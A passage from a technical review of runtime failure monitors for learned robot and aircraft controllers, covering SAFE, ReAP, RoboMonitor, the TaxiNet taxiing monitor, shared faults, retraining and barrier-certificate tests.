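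SAFE's simulation tests covered four combinations of robot model and benchmark, with some tasks held back from training. Given one failed and one successful run picked at random from these new tasks, the better version of SAFE gives the failed run the higher score about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best rival method and 50% for guessing. Its results range from 73% to 85% across the four combinations, so it is informative but far from reliable. SAFE also outperformed the rival methods on a real arm, in tests with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks.

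SAFE sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, but its guarantee limits false alarms, whereas the taxiing monitor's limits missed failures. Gu and colleagues calibrate on successful runs so that at most, for example, 10% of new successful runs trigger an alarm. Calibrating on successes is convenient when failures are rare or expensive to collect, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy the guarantee, however many failures it missed. The bound applies only to runs like those in the calibration set, which came from tasks SAFE was trained on.

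In two of the real-robot examples, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip. An alarm at that point can still save time by ending a hopeless attempt, but it comes too late to protect a fragile object.

### The risk of the next action

An image can look normal just before the robot makes a serious mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore designed ReAP to make two separate estimates of risk, one from the current image alone and one from a prediction of the scene after the robot carries out its next few proposed actions.

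The taxiing monitor does not need the second estimate because TaxiNet always gives the same command for the same image, so the image determines the action. Many newer robot controllers generate actions partly at random, so the same image may lead to a gentle grasp one time and a clumsy one another time. A monitor that receives only the image must rate both the same.

ReAP learns from runs whose final outcome is known, without any record of when a mistake happened. Every image in a successful run has a target risk of 0, while in a failed run the target rises linearly from 0 to 1. If a failed run has 101 images, the 51st has a target of 0.5, whether the robot dropped a cup near the beginning or near the end. This saves people from marking each mistake by hand, but it means the output is not a probability of failure.

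The main measure in the experiments combines accuracy with how early the alarm comes, and higher is better. On the OpenVLA model, the current-image estimate scored 0.671 and the action-based estimate scored 0.683. Raising an alarm when either exceeded its threshold scored 0.701. When Liu and colleagues replaced the proposed actions with actions from another run of the same task, the action-based estimate's score fell to 0.618, which is good evidence that ReAP uses the actions as well as the image.

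Combining the two estimates brings a modest gain and may cause more false alarms. Each estimate has its own threshold, so if each raises false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the combination could do so on as many as 10%.

Across four simulated tests, ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 80%, and its first alarm came about 40% of the way through a failed run, with missed failures counted as 100%. Its balanced accuracy also averaged 80% on three real-robot tasks: folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes. On the combined measure, ReAP did better than SAFE at stacking plates and picking up cubes but slightly worse at folding cloth.

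An action-based monitor could in principle compare the robot's proposed action with a fallback's action and choose the less risky one. But ReAP learned from actions proposed by the robot's own controller, and a fallback may command movements that never appeared in those runs. Liu and colleagues didn't test this comparison, since the real robot continued despite the alarms.

### Packing reels on a real robot

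RoboMonitor is a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters whose alarms change what the robot does. It first learned to predict how the scene would change after the robot's commands, using 25 hours of robot recordings without failure labels. It then learned from a much smaller set of labelled runs to report the current stage of the task, whether something has gone wrong, and whether the task is complete. At run time, each judgement uses camera images from eight recent time steps and takes about 0.2 seconds.

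It learns to recognise stages from far fewer labelled runs than it needs to recognise failures. With 52 labelled runs, it identified the stage correctly 93% of the time, but its average precision for failures, a measure that rewards ranking real failures above normal moments, was only 46%, compared with 59% for a rival model trained on the same labels. With 100 labelled runs, its stage accuracy hardly changed, but its average precision for failures rose to 72%, overtaking the rival's.

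Ajith and colleagues then connected the monitor to a system that chooses the robot's next skill and starts a preset recovery when the monitor reports a failure. They ran 40 simulated trials of sorting tools and 40 real trials in which two arms passed a reel between them and packed it in a box.

| | Packing reels, real robot | Sorting tools, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that occurred | 18 | 12 |
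| Failures detected | 15 | 11 |
| Successful recoveries | 13 | 11 |
| Unnecessary recoveries | 0 | 0 |
| Trials completed | 35 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

On the real robot, the system recovered from 13 of 18 failures (72%). The monitor missed three of the other five, and recovery failed in the remaining two, so a better monitor alone would not have fixed all five.

The samples are too small to give precise rates. Detecting 15 of 18 failures is consistent with a true detection rate from about 59% to 96%, and a system with no unnecessary recoveries in 40 trials could still start one in up to 7% of trials. There was also no comparison group without the monitor, so it is unclear how many reels the robot would have packed anyway.

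Even so, these trials measure whether the robot finishes the job after an alarm, which the detection scores for SPARQ, SAFE and ReAP do not. They can do this safely because a missed grasp usually leaves the reel within reach and the arm can try again. The monitor only has to detect a mistake after it happens, whereas a monitor for a car or an aircraft has to raise the alarm before a crash.

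## Failures the monitor misses

Gupta et al. and Chakraborty et al. both mapped the taxiing monitor's mistakes and found most of them next to the boundary of the tube, where a slight change in position or heading turns a safe run into a failure. The monitor also did badly with a kind of runway marking that never appeared in its training images.

### Lookalike images at the boundary of the tube

Both papers include a pair of test images that look nearly the same. The monitor flagged the image that would have led to safe taxiing and missed the one that would have led the aircraft off the runway.

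The earlier example of an aircraft 9.5 m from the centreline shows how fine the distinction can be. With perfect vision, the aircraft reaches 9.99 m from the centreline if its nose initially points 10.8 degrees outward, and 10.01 m if it points 11.1 degrees outward. If the camera's field of view is 60 degrees, this 0.3-degree difference shifts the scene by about one pixel in the monitor's 224-pixel-wide image.

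A miss like this does little harm, since the aircraft goes only 1 cm past the limit. But the monitor would probably miss the failure on later images too, because an aircraft that barely fails stays close to the boundary of the tube until it reaches the edge.

In other places, a small change in starting position changes the outcome abruptly. If a painted strip is in view from one position but not from the one next to it, one aircraft may follow the centreline while the other follows the strip off the runway. The aircraft end up metres apart even though their starting images look alike. The monitor has more chances to catch the failure here, because the two paths soon separate and the later images differ. Neither paper reports how far the aircraft went off the runway after a miss, so it's unclear how many of the misses were serious.

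A safety margin in the labels would make the monitor's mistakes less dangerous. Engineers could label a state unsafe if the aircraft comes within 0.5 m of the runway edge, instead of only if it crosses the edge. The monitor would still misclassify images near the new boundary, but most of those aircraft would stay on the runway. Moving the boundary at KMWH inward by 0.5 m on each side would raise the unsafe share of states moderately, from about 26% to about 30%.

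This margin doesn't help where the outcome changes abruptly, because a state right beside a failure may clear the edge by several metres. There, engineers could also label as unsafe every state within, say, 0.5 m and 1 degree of an unsafe one. Lowering the monitor's threshold also catches more failures, but engineers can't control which extra states it flags.

### Dangers that one image can't show

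Sometimes the outcome depends on something that isn't in the image, such as the car's speed. Suppose a car is 15 m behind a stopped lorry and its controller brakes at 5 m/s². From 10 m/s the car stops in 10 m, but from 14 m/s it needs 19.6 m and hits the lorry. A sharp photograph taken at the start is the same in both cases, so a classifier that receives only the photograph must flag both cases or neither.

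*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* proves that any filter that works from the image gives the same decision for all states that produce the same image, so it is wrong about at least one of them if they differ in safety. A second image encoder can recover details that the first one discarded, but not details the camera didn't record.

The same paper measures how many safe actions a filter must refuse because of this. It sorts recorded actions into groups with similar images and similar commands, then counts the safe actions that share a group with an unsafe one. Suppose 800 of 10,000 safe actions do. A filter that makes one decision per group can refuse an unsafe action only by refusing its whole group, so to catch every unsafe action it must refuse at least those 800 safe ones, or 8%. A trained classifier can distinguish between actions in the same group,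 so the 8% isn't a hard limit on a real monitor. The percentage is more useful for comparing image encoders before building a monitor on them.

A second image would distinguish the two cars. A tenth of a second earlier, the slower car was 16 m from the lorry and the faster one 16.4 m, so the lorry's image has since grown by about 7% for the slower car and 9% for the faster one. A speedometer reading would distinguish them more simply. Adding either input to the taxiing monitor would also require labels for other speeds.

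A controller can also use past images to estimate how likely the system is to be unsafe, instead of only classifying it as safe or unsafe. In *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026), the controller combines all its past observations and commands into a belief, a probability distribution over the states the system could be in, and checks the safety limits against that whole distribution. For example, a car with no speedometer could brake because there is a 10% chance that it is going too fast to stop.

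In their experiment with the pan of wax, Kim and colleagues measured how a hidden quantity, the wax's temperature, can affect a safety filter. The robot had to lift the pan off a hotplate before the wax overheated. A filter that used only colour images failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used an infrared camera succeeded in all 20. They estimate that a colour image removes about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, and an infrared image about 80%.

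A cheaper remedy than putting an infrared camera on every robot is to use infrared images during training and only colour images at run time. This made the robot safer but also more cautious. The training probably taught the model to keep track of temperature from indirect signs, such as visible melting, which is only possible when such signs exist.

### Yellow lines and other unfamiliar features

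One of the test runways has yellow lines that confuse TaxiNet. None of the training runways had any, and the monitor did not predict the resulting failures well. Neither paper counts these misses, but on the two test runways the 2024 monitor never missed more than 4.7% of unsafe images for any reason, even before calibration. Its recall could be far lower on a runway where yellow lines caused most of the failures.

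Colour may explain why the yellow lines caused trouble twice. TaxiNet's input is grey, so a yellow line may look much like the white ones it learned to follow, but the monitor's input is in colour, which makes the yellow line new to it.

Researchers could recolour the lines in some training images, but they would also have to run TaxiNet on the recoloured images and recompute the tube, because the labels depend on how TaxiNet steers. This would deal with yellow lines, but other unfamiliar markings would still have to be discovered in the same way. Both papers conclude that monitors need continual updates as more failures are found.

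A failure monitor has no category for images unlike any it was trained on, so it can give a strange image a very low probability of being unsafe. A novelty detector learns only what familiar images look like and flags everything else. It would catch yellow lines, but because it doesn't estimate whether harm would follow, it would pass a dangerous but familiar view from near the edge.

Combining the monitor with a novelty detector can catch more failures. Suppose 90 of 100 unsafe images show familiar scenes and 10 show yellow lines, and the monitor flags 88 of the familiar scenes and 3 of the images with yellow lines. If a novelty detector flags 9 of the 10 images with yellow lines, the pair catches at least 97 unsafe images, compared with 91 for the monitor alone. The second detector only adds flags, so any guarantee on the monitor's recall also holds for the pair.

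To find out when the monitor is unreliable, the novelty detector has to compare new images with the monitor's own training images. The ensemble and SCOD methods that Chakraborty and colleagues tested instead measure how unfamiliar an image is to TaxiNet. The monitor and TaxiNet learned from different images, so an image can be new to one and familiar to the other.

The main drawback of a novelty detector is false alarms. On a runway with yellow lines along its whole length, it might flag every image, even when the aircraft is taxiing perfectly along the centreline. The slowing fallback would then stop the aircraft after 50 m. It would make more sense to let only the failure monitor trigger the fallback. A flag from the novelty detector could instead limit the aircraft's speed and save the image for researchers to label later.

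Some robots already combine detectors. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot systems, describes ThriftyDAgger, which calls a human supervisor when a situation is unfamiliar or when the robot seems likely to fail its task. It sets the thresholds for both conditions to fit a budget for the supervisor's time. In one study, ten people played a memory game while supervising simulated robots that inserted pegs, and they did better at both tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with the next-best methods. The budget keeps the number of alarms manageable, but some unfamiliar dangers may not trigger one.

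The other example, Sentinel, combines a detector for erratic movements with one for robots that move steadily but make no progress. Together they found 18% more failures than either did alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which also presents Sentinel, warns that some failures may be of neither type. Sentinel also detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them. Neither taxiing paper tests a combination of detectors, so it is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that one would help that aircraft.

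### When one fault disables both

TaxiNet and its monitor receive the same camera image. Suppose the camera freezes when the aircraft is 1 m from the centreline and parallel to it. TaxiNet correctly commands a gentle turn toward the centreline, but the image never changes, so it keeps commanding the same turn. The aircraft crosses the centreline and leaves the runway on the far side after about 18 seconds. By then the monitor has classified the same harmless image as safe about 460 times, so it never triggers the GPS fallback that would have kept the aircraft on the runway.

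Shared faults like this make it misleading to multiply error rates. Suppose the controller would fail in 1% of runs and the monitor misses 1% of those failures. With no other failures, 1 run in 10,000 ends in an accident. If the camera also freezes in 1 run in 1,000, and this always leads to an accident, the total rises to about 11 in 10,000. Even a perfect image classifier could reduce it only to 10 in 10,000.

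Gao and colleagues list other faults that can disable a controller and its safeguards together, including faults in shared memory, power supplies, scheduling and position estimates. They recommend separating these resources where possible. One tool reserves memory bandwidth for critical programs, but its guarantees are for ordinary processors and don't directly apply to the graphics processors that often run vision networks. Checking timestamps takes little computation and would catch the frozen camera, unless the camera puts new timestamps on old pictures.

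The survey infers this risk from how robots are built and gives no figure for how often controllers and monitors fail together. It does report a related measurement from *The Gate, Not the Cache*. To save computing time, a robot's network processed only selected parts of each image, and the selection depended on the network's own earlier shortcuts. When the network skipped 90% of the image data and reused old results instead, the robot's success rate fell from 100% to 68%. It fell to 31% when the skipped data were deleted. The error checks tested on the robot's actions detected neither drop. Refreshing the selection with a separate pass over the full image restored the success rate to 98%.

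In the wax experiment, another measured case, the filter and its fallback both worked from colour images. The missing temperature information therefore affected both whether the filter intervened and what the fallback did.

A separate monitor network can still make the same mistakes as the network it checks. The five versions of TaxiNet described earlier all made the same mistake in one part of the map. TaxiNet and its monitor also both learned from X-Plane images. If X-Plane has no puddles or skid marks, neither network has learned to deal with them, and tests in X-Plane won't reveal the problem. GPS position measurements or test photographs from a real runway would give more independent evidence than another classifier trained in the same simulator.

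Anomaly detectors also have limits against deliberate attacks. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) states that known guarantees assume a monitor's errors are either zero or random, which no longer holds when an attacker corrupts the monitor's inputs.

### Retraining the controller on its failures

Engineers can also use the failures they find to improve the controller, leaving fewer for the monitor to catch. Chakraborty and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on images from its unsafe states, which shrank the tube by 20% and cut the prediction error at Atlanta by 10%. All the added images came from the KMWH runway on clear mornings and clear nights, so the improvement carried over to another runway.

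The 20% figure probably understates the improvement, because the tube also contains states in which the aircraft has already left the runway, and retraining cannot make those safe. If the tube covered the narrower range of positions used in 2023, and 25.75% of states were unsafe before retraining, the number of unsafe states on the runway fell by about 31%.

Retraining has an advantage over the monitor because a failure it corrects no longer requires an alarm or a fallback. But it requires the original training data, a network that engineers can retrain, and true labels for the new images. It also can't prevent failures that would happen even with perfect vision.

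Retraining can also create failures, as it did in some Atlanta states that had been safe. Chakraborty and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, which happens when new training alters weights that an earlier skill depended on. They had tried to prevent it by training on a balance of old and new images, with extra copies of the failure images so that the network would learn from them.

A smaller tube is therefore not enough to show that an update is safe. Engineers need to compare the old and new tubes state by state, especially where the aircraft often taxis.

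### Updating the monitor and controller together

Retraining can improve a controller but make its monitor less reliable, because some of the monitor's labels are correct only for the old version. Suppose a monitor identifies all 2,575 unsafe states among 10,000, and retraining reduces the unsafe states to 2,060. If 100 of these are new, the old monitor catches only 1,960, and its recall falls from 100% to 95.1%. It also raises false alarms on 615 states that used to be unsafe, or 7.7% of the states that are now safe. The figure of 100 is invented, since the paper doesn't say how many states got worse.

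The guarantee on recall lapses as well, because the calibration images carry the old labels. A complete update would go roughly like this:

1. Retrain the controller and then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on images from across the runway and compute a new tube.
3. Relabel the monitor's training and calibration images, retrain the monitor, and set a new threshold.
4. Check that the fallback works from the states that have become unsafe. The slowing fallback needs this most, because it still relies on TaxiNet to steer.
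5. Install the controller, monitor and threshold as one version, and if something goes wrong, go back to the previous version of all three.

At the speeds reported in 2024, the computing for three runways would take about two days, with 15 hours for each tube and an hour and a half for the monitor. Engineers can save some of that time by reusing old images, except those they used to retrain the controller. TaxiNet has already learned the right answers for those images, so it may steer unusually well on them. A tube based on them would then make the controller look safer than it is, and the monitor would learn to raise too few alarms.

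Each round also leaves the monitor with fewer failures to learn from, and the remaining ones are likely to be stranger. According to Gao and colleagues, it is an open question which safety guarantees need to be checked again after an update.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect at run time that a safety certificate no longer fits the controller. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the system's state that must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of $B$. For example, if $B$ starts at 0.05, that chance is at most 5%.

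The requirement that $B$ must not rise on average depends on the controller, so a new controller can break it. The test keeps a running score $M$, which starts at 1 and changes at each step according to

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\big),$$

where $\lambda_t$ sets how strongly the score responds. Engineers must keep it small enough that the score never becomes negative. If the certificate is still valid, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 during a run is at most 5%. Suppose $\lambda$ is 5 and $B$ rises by 0.05 at every step. The score grows by a quarter each time and passes 20 after 14 steps. By then $B$ has gone from 0.05 to 0.75, so the alarm comes before the system reaches an unsafe state, where $B$ would be at least 1. A faster or more erratic change could lead to failure first, and Cao and colleagues point out that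 the test looks for evidence against the certificate and doesn't predict accidents.

They tried the test on a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, with a preset response to each alarm. It reduced the number of unsafe runs and added only 0.43 milliseconds of computing per step. Engineers can use the recorded runs to update the certificate or the controller. To use this test on the taxiing aircraft, engineers would need a certificate for the aircraft and a position measurement that doesn't come from TaxiNet.
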